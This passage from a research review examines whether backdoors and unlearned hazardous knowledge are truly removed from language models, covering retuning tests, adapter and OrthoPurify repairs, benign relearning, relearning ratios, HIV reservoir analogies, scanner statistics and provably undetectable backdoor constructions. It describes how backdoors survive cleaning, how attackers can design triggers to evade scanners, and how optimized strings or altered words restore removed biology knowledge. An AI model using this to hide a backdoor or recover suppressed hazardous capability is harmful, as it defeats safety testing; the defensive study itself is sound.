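The backdoor returned more slowly when less of the trigger's effect remained. An ordinary test, without retraining, would not have shown any of this improvement, because the attack success rate was already zero after the first round. After two passes of retraining, the rate was 100% in every row, as it was for the clean base model.

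Fu and Gao also shuffled or rotated the directions in the poisoned adapter without changing its overall size, and the backdoor then returned no faster than in the base model. The speed of its return therefore depends more on which directions survive than on the size of the remaining weights, which refines Min and colleagues' idea of distance. Rounding the projected adapter to two bits per weight hardly helped, as the backdoor still returned on 92% of prompts after one pass.

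An attacker can restore the backdoor more easily by continuing to train the cleaned adapter than by merging it and adding a new one, because projecting only $B$ leaves $A$ intact, and $A$ still responds to the trigger. In the first training step, the deleted direction received about 31 times as much of the correction as a random direction would have, so training begins to rebuild it immediately.

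### The proposed repair

Fu and Gao's first repair, dual-subspace erasure, deletes six of the eight directions from both matrices at once. After one pass of the retuning test, attack success was 0%, both on the original 12 prompts and in a larger check with 50 prompts and three runs. The loss was 1.98, slightly below the base model's 2.27, so the repaired model may have kept a small head start.

This repair removes nearly everything else the adapter had learned. Fu and Gao measured how well the model predicted harmless reference answers and found a perplexity (lower is better) of 24.1 after the repair and 24.6 with the adapter's contribution deleted. A user with the clean base model could delete the adapter instead, losing almost nothing compared with the repair and being certain that the backdoor was gone.

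The second version fills the six empty channels with directions from a harmless adapter. Perplexity falls to 6.5, and the backdoor is harder to restore. After two passes, attack success is 25% on the 12 prompts and 43% in the larger check, but it still reaches 100% after three.

Most of this resistance comes from the borrowed directions. In the larger check, the harmless adapter alone, which had never contained the backdoor, scored 42% after two passes. When Fu and Gao rotated its directions at random, keeping their sizes the same, the resistance disappeared. The added directions are a useful defence, but they make the retuning test harder to interpret, because a developer could add them to a model that still contained part of a backdoor and slow its relapse. Testers therefore need to compare the repaired model with the harmless adapter as well as with the bare base model. In the larger check,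 the repaired model and the harmless adapter had similar scores after one pass (1.3% and 0%), though the repaired model learned the triggered examples somewhat more easily.

The repair's effectiveness also depends on the model and the trigger. Erasure without the borrowed directions kept the backdoor from returning after one pass in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but in an InternLM model with 1.8 billion, the backdoor returned on every prompt. With the borrowed directions, attack success after two passes on the main model was 50% for triggers made of natural phrases or clauses within a sentence. It was 100% for a trigger based on sentence structure and for one that required two separate clauses, which is no better than the unprotected base model.

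### Models that read images and text

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar repair on larger models, which describe pictures and answer questions about them. The backdoors made the models write "you have been hacked lol" when a picture contained the trigger. The method, OrthoPurify, can be used without knowing the trigger. It briefly trains the original weights on 64 clean examples and compares the resulting changes with those in the suspect model. Most of the suspect model's main directions of change are within 30 degrees of one in the clean version, but a few are more than 70 degrees from any of them. OrthoPurify removes those that differ by more than 50 degrees.

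This reduced attack success to 0% in every test across two models, two tasks and six attacks. It also weakened the weight changes along the suspicious directions by at least 83%, whereas four older methods weakened them by at most 7% and sometimes strengthened them. To check that the choice of directions mattered, Yang and colleagues deleted the same number of directions at random, and attack success ranged from 0% to 100%.

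Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, testing two of the attacks on a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. With the older methods, the backdoor was strong again after as few as 50 examples. With OrthoPurify, it returned much more slowly. They conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because it didn't include retraining a model that had never had the backdoor. OrthoPurify's curve might match a clean model's or rise faster. Two of the three comparisons are also weak because attack success was already high before retraining, at 99–100% for the original backdoored model and 51–60% for a model treated with a pruning method. The third, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, began near zero (0.6% and 3.7%), so it is the fairest evidence that OrthoPurify leaves less of the backdoor behind.

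### Limits on what the test covers

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small models. Fu and Gao suppressed backdoors in models with up to 7 billion parameters, but they report retuning results only for models with up to 3 billion. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the backdoor returned completely after one pass of retuning, with a loss of just 0.08, so there is no sign that larger models are safer. None of these studies tested a backdoor that depends on a date, a long conversation or the tools available to an agent.

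The tester also has to know the trigger and the behaviour to write the training examples. A rough guess may be enough for a very small model, but probably not for a larger one. Fu and Gao tried 20 phrases, including the real trigger, variations on it and unrelated text such as "hello". Before any cleaning, these set off the backdoor 60% of the time in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 5% in the one with 3 billion and 13% in the one with 7 billion. Retraining on a phrase that doesn't set off the original backdoor may teach the model a new one.

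If a scan of the original model doesn't recover the trigger, the tester can plant a known backdoor in a copy, clean the copy, and run the retuning test on it. A quick relapse would be good reason to distrust the cleaning method, but a slow one would be much weaker evidence about a backdoor with a different kind of trigger. In Fu and Gao's experiments, projection completely stopped the backdoor triggered by the code comment, but the one triggered by sentence structure still worked on 54% of prompts.

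*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a case in which a stand-in backdoor would have given the wrong answer. The researchers were testing a backdoored retriever, the part of an AI search system that selects documents. They planted a second backdoor that made triggered queries return one particular document, then trained it away. The second backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and then fell to 0%, but the original backdoor still worked.

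## Telling a relapse from new learning

A relapse test can mislead a tester in two ways. The test may teach a clean model the unwanted behaviour, which the tester may mistake for a relapse. Or the removal method may only have made the model hard to train, so that it relearns the behaviour slowly and seems clean.

### The objection to relapse tests

In 2025, Feng and colleagues argued that much of the evidence against unlearning could come from the tests themselves. For example, they questioned a result from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on five samples. Its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost the 64.4% it had before unlearning. Feng and colleagues describe the five samples as part of the retain set, but according to Łucki and colleagues' table they came from the forget set, so they were abstracts of papers on the forbidden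 subject. Still, ten passages of permitted biology from the retain set worked nearly as well, raising the score to 61.6%.

Feng and colleagues' first concern is that training a model on some facts can improve its score on others, even ones it never knew. They cite the Phi-1.5 model that picked up accidental patterns in questions about invented authors.

Their second concern is that a prompt can contain answers. Łucki and colleagues had found a string of 100 tokens that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% when they put it before each question. Choosing one of four options takes two bits of information, so supplying 55% of the answers to about 1,300 questions would take

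$$1300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

The string therefore has room for the answers. To show that this might matter, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it and seven of the questions to optimise a similar string. The string raised the ordinary version of the model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. That version had never undergone unlearning, so the gain could not have come from reversing it.

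Recovery also depended on the test format. With the 100-token string, the RMU model chose the right letter 53.9% of the time but was right only 26.3% of the time when it had to write out the answer.

### Which results survive

The bit count shows that the string could hold the answers, but not how the answers would have got into it. Łucki and colleagues optimised it on six questions, so the search had no feedback on the other 1,267. Feng and colleagues' own string has the same limitation. It may have helped the small model take the test or use knowledge it already had. Still, their experiment shows that a string can raise a score by 14 points without undoing any unlearning. The 53.9% is therefore weak evidence unless the tester runs the same search on a reference model.

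Methods that can't supply the model with answers give better evidence. For example, Łucki and colleagues removed a direction from each layer's activations, which fully restored the RMU model's score. They had used the original model to find those directions, so they repeated the experiment without it, finding the directions by comparing the RMU model's own activations on hazardous prompts and on harmless text. The score still rose to between 52.5% and 54.6%.

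Inserting spaces and characters such as "~" into the words that set off RMU's scrambling brought the RMU model's score on the altered questions within 2.2 points of the original model's. The added characters contain no information about biology, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights.

The fine-tuning result for RMU also points to relapse rather than new learning. After fine-tuning on ten permitted passages, the model answered about 400 more questions correctly. The passages could not have contained that many answers. Better test-taking, such as choosing the longest option, might explain part of the gain, but not a rise to 61.6% accuracy.

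The evidence against NPO is weaker. Ten retain-set samples raised an NPO model's score from 29.5% to 52.7%, but these samples were multiple-choice questions, which may have taught the model to handle the format. Feng and colleagues found much less recovery in NPO models when they compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the answer letters.

Deeb and Roger's results on held-out facts also hold, because their never-trained model stayed close to chance after the same kind of retraining. Results on invented authors need a similar control. Feng and colleagues ask testers to set an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add to the model, and to report scores in several formats. Both are sensible, but testers still need a never-trained model for comparison.

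In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show how much a test alone can teach a model. Their test uses no images and applies to image classifiers that have unlearned one class, such as cats. They generated random activations, picked those hardest for the classifier's last layer to classify, labelled them as the forgotten class and retrained that layer on them. Even classifiers that had never seen the class then recognised an average of 33% of its images on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100, up from zero. On CIFAR-10, a cleaning method based on ordinary fine-tuning ended at 32%, which is no evidence of a relapse because classifiers that had never seen the class did about as well. Another method, DELETE, ended at 95%, far enough above that baseline to be evidence of a relapse.

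### Fine-tuning on text without the answers

In benign relearning, a model regains removed knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text that doesn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tests this with text that is closely, loosely or not at all related to the forgotten subject. Its results suggested that closely related text restores the most knowledge.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this was largely because of how the benchmark measured recovery. The benchmark trained each model for one pass through its set of texts, and since the sets differed in size, some models got more training steps than others. When the researchers gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as text about Harry.

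They suspected that sentence form mattered more than subject. To test this, they made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten invented authors and tested it on the authors' full names. They fine-tuned it either on other questions about the same authors or on questions about different authors in the form "What is the full name of the author born in…?" They also ran both kinds of fine-tuning on a model that had never learned the ten authors.

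| Fine-tuning steps | Names recovered after training on the same authors | Names recovered after training on the same sentence form | Never-trained model, either kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The last column shows that the training questions didn't teach the never-trained model a single name. The unlearned model must therefore have retained the names rather than learned them from those questions.

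Yoon and colleagues say the model recovers because unlearning mainly suppresses the opening words of its answers, which are all much the same ("The full name of the author is…"). The name itself is less affected. When they supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed them with the right name about 90% of the time, without any fine-tuning. Training on the same kind of sentence about other people leads the model to write the opening again, which it then completes with the name.

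Another test used ten questions about Harry Potter. Descriptive text containing full or partial answers to five of them restored little. Similar questions about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters restored much more, sometimes to the original level.

They also took a passage about two enzymes from the WMDP forget set and replaced its key terms with nonsense, so that "caravans" contained a "basilican motif". After about 24 steps of training on this passage, the model had recovered almost all of the true facts, which it could hardly have learned from the altered text. This test had only five questions, and the test with invented authors had few names, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the same pattern appeared with three unlearning methods and in a second family of models.

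A relapse test should therefore include harmless text in the same form as the removed material. Deeb and Roger's test does this, because its training and validation questions share a format. Yoon and colleagues propose that developers also reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. With enough unlearning, the model then did not reveal the names at any point during the fine-tuning, and it no longer produced them when given the opening words. A different kind of fine-tuning might still recover them.

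### Interruption and reinfection

If the behaviour returns after fine-tuning on unrelated text, something was left in the model. Such text may weaken whatever is suppressing the behaviour, but it doesn't supply the behaviour, much as stopping a patient's HIV drugs doesn't introduce the virus. A return after fine-tuning on the forgotten material doesn't show that anything was left, because a model with no trace of the knowledge could learn it from that material, just as a patient with no virus left could be infected by a new exposure.

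Many tests fall between the two:

| What the tester does | Could it supply the answers? | What a return shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the weights or removes a fixed direction | No | The knowledge was still there |
| Trains on filler or unrelated text | Hardly | The knowledge was probably still there |
| Trains on similar questions about other things, or on other removed facts | Only through accidental patterns | The same, if a never-trained reference stays near chance |
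| Trains on passages about the forgotten subject | Some of them | Little, unless the reference learns more slowly |
| Trains on the answers, or on triggered examples of a backdoor | Yes | Nothing, unless the reference learns more slowly |

*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for testing models that handle both images and text, applies the same reasoning. Its retraining data may be related to the forgotten material but never includes the test questions. If a model recovers faster than a reference model, the framework treats this as evidence of leftover information, but it does not treat a high final score after unlimited retraining as evidence.

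The retuning test for backdoors always trains the model on examples of the backdoor behaviour, so the test itself could teach the model the backdoor again. A tester who knows the trigger can also fine-tune the cleaned model on ordinary text and then try the trigger. If the backdoor works again, it was almost certainly still in the weights. If it doesn't, the retuning test is still worth running, because ordinary text may not disturb whatever is suppressing the backdoor.

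### When slow relearning looks like absence

The second error is to infer from slow relearning that a model has little left to recover. In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi show why this is wrong. They report training language models of up to about a billion parameters from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents.

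To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model trained without filtering. These are the results for the largest models.

| Model | Medical fine-tuning needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents filtered | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Documents filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 times |
| Individual medical tokens filtered | 0.23 million | 2.2 times |
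| Documents filtered, with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The DETER model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model because it was more resistant to learning. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the difference, since both models had trained on the same filtered text and the DETER model had also processed medical documents during the suppression steps. In a smaller model, suppression slowed relearning even when the researchers hadn't filtered out any medical text.

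Resistance to relearning a capability and absence of that capability can therefore occur separately. Similarly, the CCR5 mutation makes a patient's cells hard for HIV to infect, whether or not any virus is still hidden in the body.

Glarou and Jaggi don't claim that suppression removes knowledge, and they leave open whether their models differ in how much medical knowledge remains. They also point out that the extra protection is small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the model's original training, and every model reached the target.

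The score before fine-tuning poorly predicted how well a model resisted it. In one comparison of small models, two ways of running the suppression raised the loss on medical text by 0.47 and 10.99. The second looked far more effective, but both models needed about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning as the filtered model.

A simplified piece of theory helps to explain slow relearning. If the loss is a smooth bowl, the number of steps that gradient descent needs is at most about

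$$\kappa \ln\frac{G_{\text{start}}}{G_{\text{target}}},$$

where $G$ is how far the loss is above its minimum and $\kappa$, the condition number, measures how unevenly the bowl curves. Doubling $\kappa$ doubles the limit, while doubling the starting gap adds only about $0.7\kappa$ steps. A developer can therefore slow relearning a great deal by making the model harder to train, without making it know less. Real networks don't have such simple losses, but *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses the same kind of reasoning to conclude that the delay reflects both the model's current performance and the difficulty of training it. As the title says, its method is designed to make the delay as long as possible, so a long delay in such a model is weak evidence of removal.

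How slowly a model relearns may also depend on the type of attack. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) warns that the failure of ordinary relearning attacks on image classifiers "does not imply safety". Its attack uses a few images of the forgotten class to restore the part of the last layer that recognised it. When Dehghani and colleagues tried this with five images on CIFAR-10 classifiers cleaned by the unlearning method DELETE, recognition of the forgotten class rose from zero to an average of 76%, but it rose to only 11% in classifiers that had never seen the class.

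### A relearning ratio

Testers can compare the cleaned model with the never-trained reference using a single ratio:

$$R(s) = \frac{N_{\text{reference}}(s)}{N_{\text{cleaned}}(s)}.$$

Here $N(s)$ is the amount of fine-tuning, in steps or tokens, that a model needs to reach a chosen score $s$. A high value of the measure above is a warning sign because it means the cleaned model had a head start. Dorna and colleagues' ratio of gains and the Anamnesis Index, an older measure described in *Machine Unlearning* (2024), work the other way round. On both, a value well below 1 suggests that information remains in the model.

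Suppose a reference model that was never trained on the forbidden knowledge needs 800 training steps to score 60% on a test of it, and a tester gives three cleaned models the same training.

| Cleaned model | Steps to reach 60% | $R$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16 | Large head start, so much of the knowledge probably remained |
| B | 760 | 1.05 | No clear head start |
| C | 4,000 | 0.2 | Resistant to relearning, but may still have the knowledge |

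Complete removal should produce a result like Model B's, but that result doesn't prove removal. The value would also be 1 if a method left enough knowledge to halve the training needed but made the model learn half as fast. And if the reference's result varies between 700 and 900 steps from run to run, the difference between 1.05 and 0.95 is too small to be meaningful.

Model C is not five times cleaner than model B. Its low value shows that relearning is expensive, which may be all a developer wants, but the tester needs an interruption test to find out whether the knowledge is still there. If the filtered model serves as an approximate reference for Glarou and Jaggi's results, $R$ is about 0.05 for DETER and 0.7 for RMU. (The reference is approximate because some medical text got through the filter.)

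With Fu and Gao's adapters, the base model took two passes and the cleaned model took one, a ratio of about 2. The ratio is imprecise because it is based on whole passes.

The tester should calculate $R$ for several target scores, because a cleaned model may recover some knowledge at once and then improve slowly, giving a high $R$ for a low target and a low $R$ for a high one. Xiao and colleagues point out that gains are hard to compare when the models start from different scores, so they also compared versions of their models that had almost the same score before retraining. The tester must also search for training settings equally thoroughly for both models. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest for each model.

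A ratio measured on one subject may not apply to another. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after a short relearning attack. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the retrained model, but on photographs of celebrities, they all produced more. Each figure came from a single run, but the reversal is a good reason to measure the ratio on the material the developer removed.

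If the reference reaches the target in 800 steps and the cleaned model still hasn't after 10,000, the tester knows only that $R$ is below 0.08. A model too damaged to learn anything would give the same result, so the tester also needs to check for the kind of collapse that Ataee and Triantafillou found.

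## What a negative result is worth

A tester who finds no backdoor or dangerous capability still has to estimate how likely it is that one remains. HIV researchers have worked on the same problem in patients who test negative, and their methods carry over to AI models. In both fields, the main difficulty is that the estimate depends heavily on assumptions the test can't check.

### Reading a reservoir from a quiet year

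HIV researchers disagree about how much a treatment must shrink the reservoir to keep the virus away for an average of one year without drugs. A 2014 model by Hill and colleagues put the reduction at more than 2,000-fold, while *HIV Reactivation from Latency after Treatment Interruption* (Pinkevych, Cromer and colleagues, 2015) put it at about 60-fold.

Pinkevych and colleagues used data on 100 patients from four studies of treatment interruption. For about a week after patients stopped their drugs, hardly anyone had detectable virus, because the drugs took time to leave the body and the virus took time to grow. After that, the share of patients still without detectable virus fell exponentially, as it would if a growing infection had the same chance of starting every day. The curves implied an average of one successful reactivation every 5.1 to 7.6 days, depending on the study, and every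 6 days overall. A reservoir $R$ times smaller should reactivate $R$ times less often, so if $d$ is the usual gap between reactivations and $T$ the delay that researchers want,

$$R = \frac{T}{d} = \frac{365}{6} \approx 61.$$

The 2014 model took its rate from a study that had inferred it from how fast HIV becomes resistant to drugs. That rate was about 24 times higher, or one successful reactivation every quarter of a day. Putting 0.25 into the same formula gives 1,460, so the assumed rate accounts for most of the disagreement. (Both figures count only reactivations that start a growing infection. The 200 a day mentioned earlier include the many that die out.)

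A second method supports the slower rate. Pinkevych and colleagues compared the sizes of the genetically distinct families of virus that appeared in six patients after the interruption. A family that starts later is smaller, and the size differences implied a gap of 3.6 days between starts.

Other researchers questioned whether the 6-day figure would hold if patients differ in how often their virus reactivates. The argument led to a model in which several cells can reactivate before the virus reaches a detectable level. In *Models of SIV rebound after treatment interruption that involve multiple reactivation events* (2020), van Dorp, Conway and colleagues tested a refined version on macaques infected with SIV, a relative of HIV. It fitted the data much better than a single-reactivation model, mainly because of animals whose virus returned early and grew slowly.

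The choice of model changes how researchers interpret a trial. In one small study, the virus took a median of about seven weeks to return in patients who had responded to a drug that slows cell division. *Anti-proliferative therapy for HIV cure* (Reeves, Duke and colleagues, 2017) calculates that this delay implies a 7-fold reduction in the reservoir on Pinkevych's estimates and a 50-fold reduction on Hill's.

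Even with an agreed rate, one patient's result is very imprecise. If reactivations come every $d$ days on average, the chance of having none for $t$ days is

$$e^{-t/d}.$$

The virus returned in one of the Boston patients after 84 days. With a reservoir of ordinary size, the chance of the virus taking that long to return would be less than one in a million, so the transplant had shrunk the reservoir. But the 95% range for the reduction runs from about 4-fold to 553-fold.

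### From negative tests to a chance of cure

Hill and colleagues combined laboratory tests with time off treatment by Bayesian updating. They began with a prior, which gives each possible reservoir size a probability based on the laboratory results. They then multiplied each probability by the chance that a reservoir of that size would stay quiet for as long as the patient's had:

$$P(\text{size} \mid \text{quiet for } t) \propto P(\text{size}) \times P(\text{quiet for } t \mid \text{size}).$$

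Their example is a patient who had one infected cell per million before an experimental treatment. Afterwards, a laboratory tests 100 million cells and finds no virus. Without the treatment, about 100 of those cells would have been positive, so the reservoir has probably shrunk at least 100-fold. But the test is little evidence of a much larger reduction. In this model, most patients need more than a 10,000-fold reduction to be cured, so the chance of a cure at this point is about 1%.

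The estimate then rises slowly as the patient spends longer off the drugs without rebound. After three months, the most likely reduction is around 500-fold, with a 95% range of 110 to 7,900. After two years, it is around 3,500-fold, with a range of 250 to 50,000. The chance of a cure doesn't pass 90% until the patient has gone more than ten years without rebound. These figures depend on the reactivation rate in the 2014 model. If reactivation were slower, each month without rebound would be weaker evidence of a small reservoir, but a reservoir of any given size would also be less likely to cause a rebound.

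Gupta and colleagues calculated the London patient's 98% chance of cure in a similar way, from 29 months without rebound and the failure to recover any virus from 24 million cells in the laboratory. They also had to assume how many of the cells HIV normally infects now came from the donor and were therefore resistant.

| Share of target cells assumed to be resistant | Chance of no rebound in 70 years |
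|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 90% | Over 99% |

Donor cells made up about 99% of the T cells in his blood, but the share in other tissues could have been lower, so the researchers tried several values. The effect resembles herd immunity. Once enough cells are resistant, each infected cell infects fewer than one other on average, and the infection dies out.

The 98% is therefore the chance that the virus stays away, not the chance that none is left. On the same evidence, but without resistant cells, the model predicts that the virus would return more often than not. A developer who reports a low probability of relapse should likewise explain how much of that estimate rests on evidence of removal and how much on a defence that makes the AI model hard to retrain.

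### Zero events in n trials

The simplest calculation for an AI model starts with a tester who runs $n$ prompts and never sees the unwanted behaviour. If it appears with probability $p$ on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing it zero times is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the tester sets that chance to 5% and solves:

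$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 prompts without a bad answer, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour appears on fewer than one prompt in 1,000.

That statement applies only to prompts of the kind the tester sampled, and only if the prompts are independent. If the tester produced the 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, there were effectively only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%.

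For a backdoor, the bound can be correct and still useless. The probability $p$ is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, multiplied by the attack success rate. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, $p$ is zero even for a backdoor that works every time. A clean model would give the same result, so testing more prompts of the same kind would not help the tester tell the two models apart.

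A tester guessing at random would need about 357 trillion guesses to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular phrase among the 119 trillion possible three-token phrases in Khilar's test model. At 1,000 guesses a second, that would take 11,000 years. Guessing phrases would never hit a trigger that lies outside the prompt, such as the tool sets on Matsuoka's list.

### How often the test misses

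To interpret a negative result, the tester needs to know the test's sensitivity, which is the share of backdoored models that it detects. Planted backdoors can supply an estimate. If the true sensitivity is $s$, the chance of detecting all of $n$ independent planted backdoors is $s^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest sensitivity that the result supports with 95% confidence:

$$s_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

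Finding 59 out of 59 supports a sensitivity of at least 95%, and finding 299 out of 299 supports at least 99%. A tester who misses one needs to find 92 out of 93 to support the same 95%.

The cleaning will remove some planted backdoors, and the tester shouldn't count those as misses. Since the tester knows the triggers, a retuning test on each cleaned copy can help show which backdoors left traces.

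The planted backdoors also need to vary as much as the ones the tester is worried about. Fifty-nine models with the same trigger and reply mostly show that the test can find that particular backdoor. Even a varied set gives little evidence about types of backdoor that nobody thought to include, so the 95% estimate should be reported with a description of the set.

### A worked update

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for triggers in text that a model has memorised. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 backdoored models, a sensitivity of 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

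Suppose a company downloads a model and, before testing, thinks there is a 10% chance that it has a working backdoor. The actual figure would depend on who trained the model and who could have altered it. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor. The scanner would catch about 88 and miss 12, while all 900 clean models would pass. Of the 912 models that pass, 12 have a backdoor, so passing the scan lowers the chance from 10% to about 1.3%.

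The general rule uses odds, meaning the probability that there is a backdoor divided by the probability that there isn't:

$$\text{odds after passing} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{share of clean models that pass}}.$$

Here the fraction is 0.12, so a pass divides the odds by about eight. A company that started at 50% would end at 11%.

The table shows what happens to the 10% under less favourable assumptions. In every row, all 900 clean models pass.

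| Assumption about the scanner | Sensitivity | Backdoored models missed, out of 100 | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does as well as in the published test | 88% | 12 | 1.3% |
| Its true sensitivity is at the low end of what 36 of 41 allows | 76% | 24 | 2.6% |
| Half the attackers designed their backdoors to evade it, and it catches 10% of those | 49% | 51 | 5.4% |
| All the attackers did, and it catches 10% | 10% | 90 | 9.1% |
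| It can't detect this kind of backdoor at all | 0% | 100 | 10% |

The 10% sensitivity against attackers who know about the scanner is also an assumption. A low figure is plausible because such attackers can use fewer poisoned examples or a trigger with no fixed wording, like the one in Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter experiment.

In the row where half the attackers prepared for the scanner, those attackers planted 45 of the 51 missed backdoors. Passing the test mostly rules out careless attackers, so the backdoors it misses are riskier than average. A second test with the same weakness would find few of them.

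The last row matters most for a cleaned model, because the scanner can miss a suppressed backdoor even after recovering its trigger. The published sensitivity, 36 of 41, was measured only on working backdoors. To check for a dormant backdoor, the tester would instead need the scanner's sensitivity on suppressed ones.

The scanner's results on clean models matter more for interpreting a positive result than a negative one. Zero false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. At that rate, a pass would still lower the probability of a backdoor from 10% to 1.7%. But the scanner would flag about 185 of the 900 clean models along with the 88 backdoored ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be real. Testing it on more clean models would take little effort and make its alarms more informative.

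### Combining several negative tests

If two tests each miss 12% of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, only about 1.4% of backdoors will get past both. If a model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before testing, passing both tests would lower that chance to about 0.2%. Testers can rarely justify multiplying the miss rates like this, because a backdoor that is hard for one test to detect is often hard for the other.

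Suppose both tests are unable to detect the same 10% of backdoors, perhaps because the trigger is a date, and each independently misses 2.4% of the rest. Each test alone then misses 12% of all backdoors, and the two together miss just over 10%. If the model passes both tests, the chance that it has a backdoor is 1.1%, only slightly lower than the 1.3% after passing one. Passing ten more tests that can't detect those same backdoors wouldn't bring the chance below 1.1%.

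The linear probe and the logit lens share a blind spot of this kind when used on RMU models. Repeated blood tests for HIV share one too. Negative results from several tests are stronger evidence when the tests work in different ways, as PCR and the outgrowth assay do for HIV.

The tester can measure how much the tests overlap by running all of them on the same planted backdoors and counting how many every test misses. The calculation for a single test then applies to the whole set. If each of 59 independent planted backdoors is caught by at least one test, that supports a combined sensitivity of 95%, without assuming that the tests are independent. The tester also has to count how many clean models fail at least one test, because each additional test can produce more false alarms.

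### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Theorists have proved that, for some backdoors, no practical test does better than the last row of the table. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors consider a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few digits in it, without the bank noticing.

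Their first construction works for any classifier. It adds a checker for digital signatures, which only someone with a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company hides a signature in the low-order digits of an application. If the signature is valid, the checker takes over and changes the decision. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption.

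Without the key, provably no efficient search can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even if the searcher can read the whole model. However, someone who inspects the model's weights may recognise the checker and so detect the backdoor.

The second construction hides the backdoor from inspection too. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained:

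$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The input is $x$, the random weights are $g_i$ and $b_i$, and training adjusts only the $w_i$. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. These weights have a regular pattern along one secret direction but look like ordinary random numbers in other directions. Adding a secret key to the input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision.

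To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which is at least as hard as finding unusually short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If finding such vectors is hard, every efficient test gives practically the same results on clean and backdoored networks, even if it uses all the weights and training data. The fraction in the formula for odds is then 1, so no number of negative results changes the tester's estimate.

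A similar construction uses another common type of network unit and depends on a different problem, finding a small hidden pattern in noisy data. In both constructions, unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the two, recover the key and use it on any other input.

Neither proof covers a language model, in which training changes all the layers, or shows how to put such a backdoor into one.

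### Whether the assumptions still hold

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, that solves some lattice problems far faster than anyone had thought possible. An efficient way to solve the lattice problems behind CLWE would undermine the second construction.

The new algorithm applies to a different kind of lattice. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that many encryption systems use structured lattices, which are more efficient because they have an extra algebraic regularity that generic lattices lack. The algorithm exploits this structure, and its advantage appears only at sizes much larger than those in use. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concludes that two of the main structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic ones are "apparently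 still standing".

CLWE relies on generic lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by cryptographers who saw the results in advance, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream generic systems and no better attack of any kind that runs on ordinary computers. Other findings in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for generic lattices. The proof about undetectable backdoors is therefore at least as secure as before.

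Two months earlier there had been some progress on a generic problem. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves certain versions of learning with errors, a close relative of CLWE, in time

$$2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)},$$

where $n$ measures the size of the problem. That is faster than exponential time, but only just, since $\ln\ln n$ is still below 3 when $n$ is a million. It is nowhere near the polynomial time that would count as efficient in the proof.

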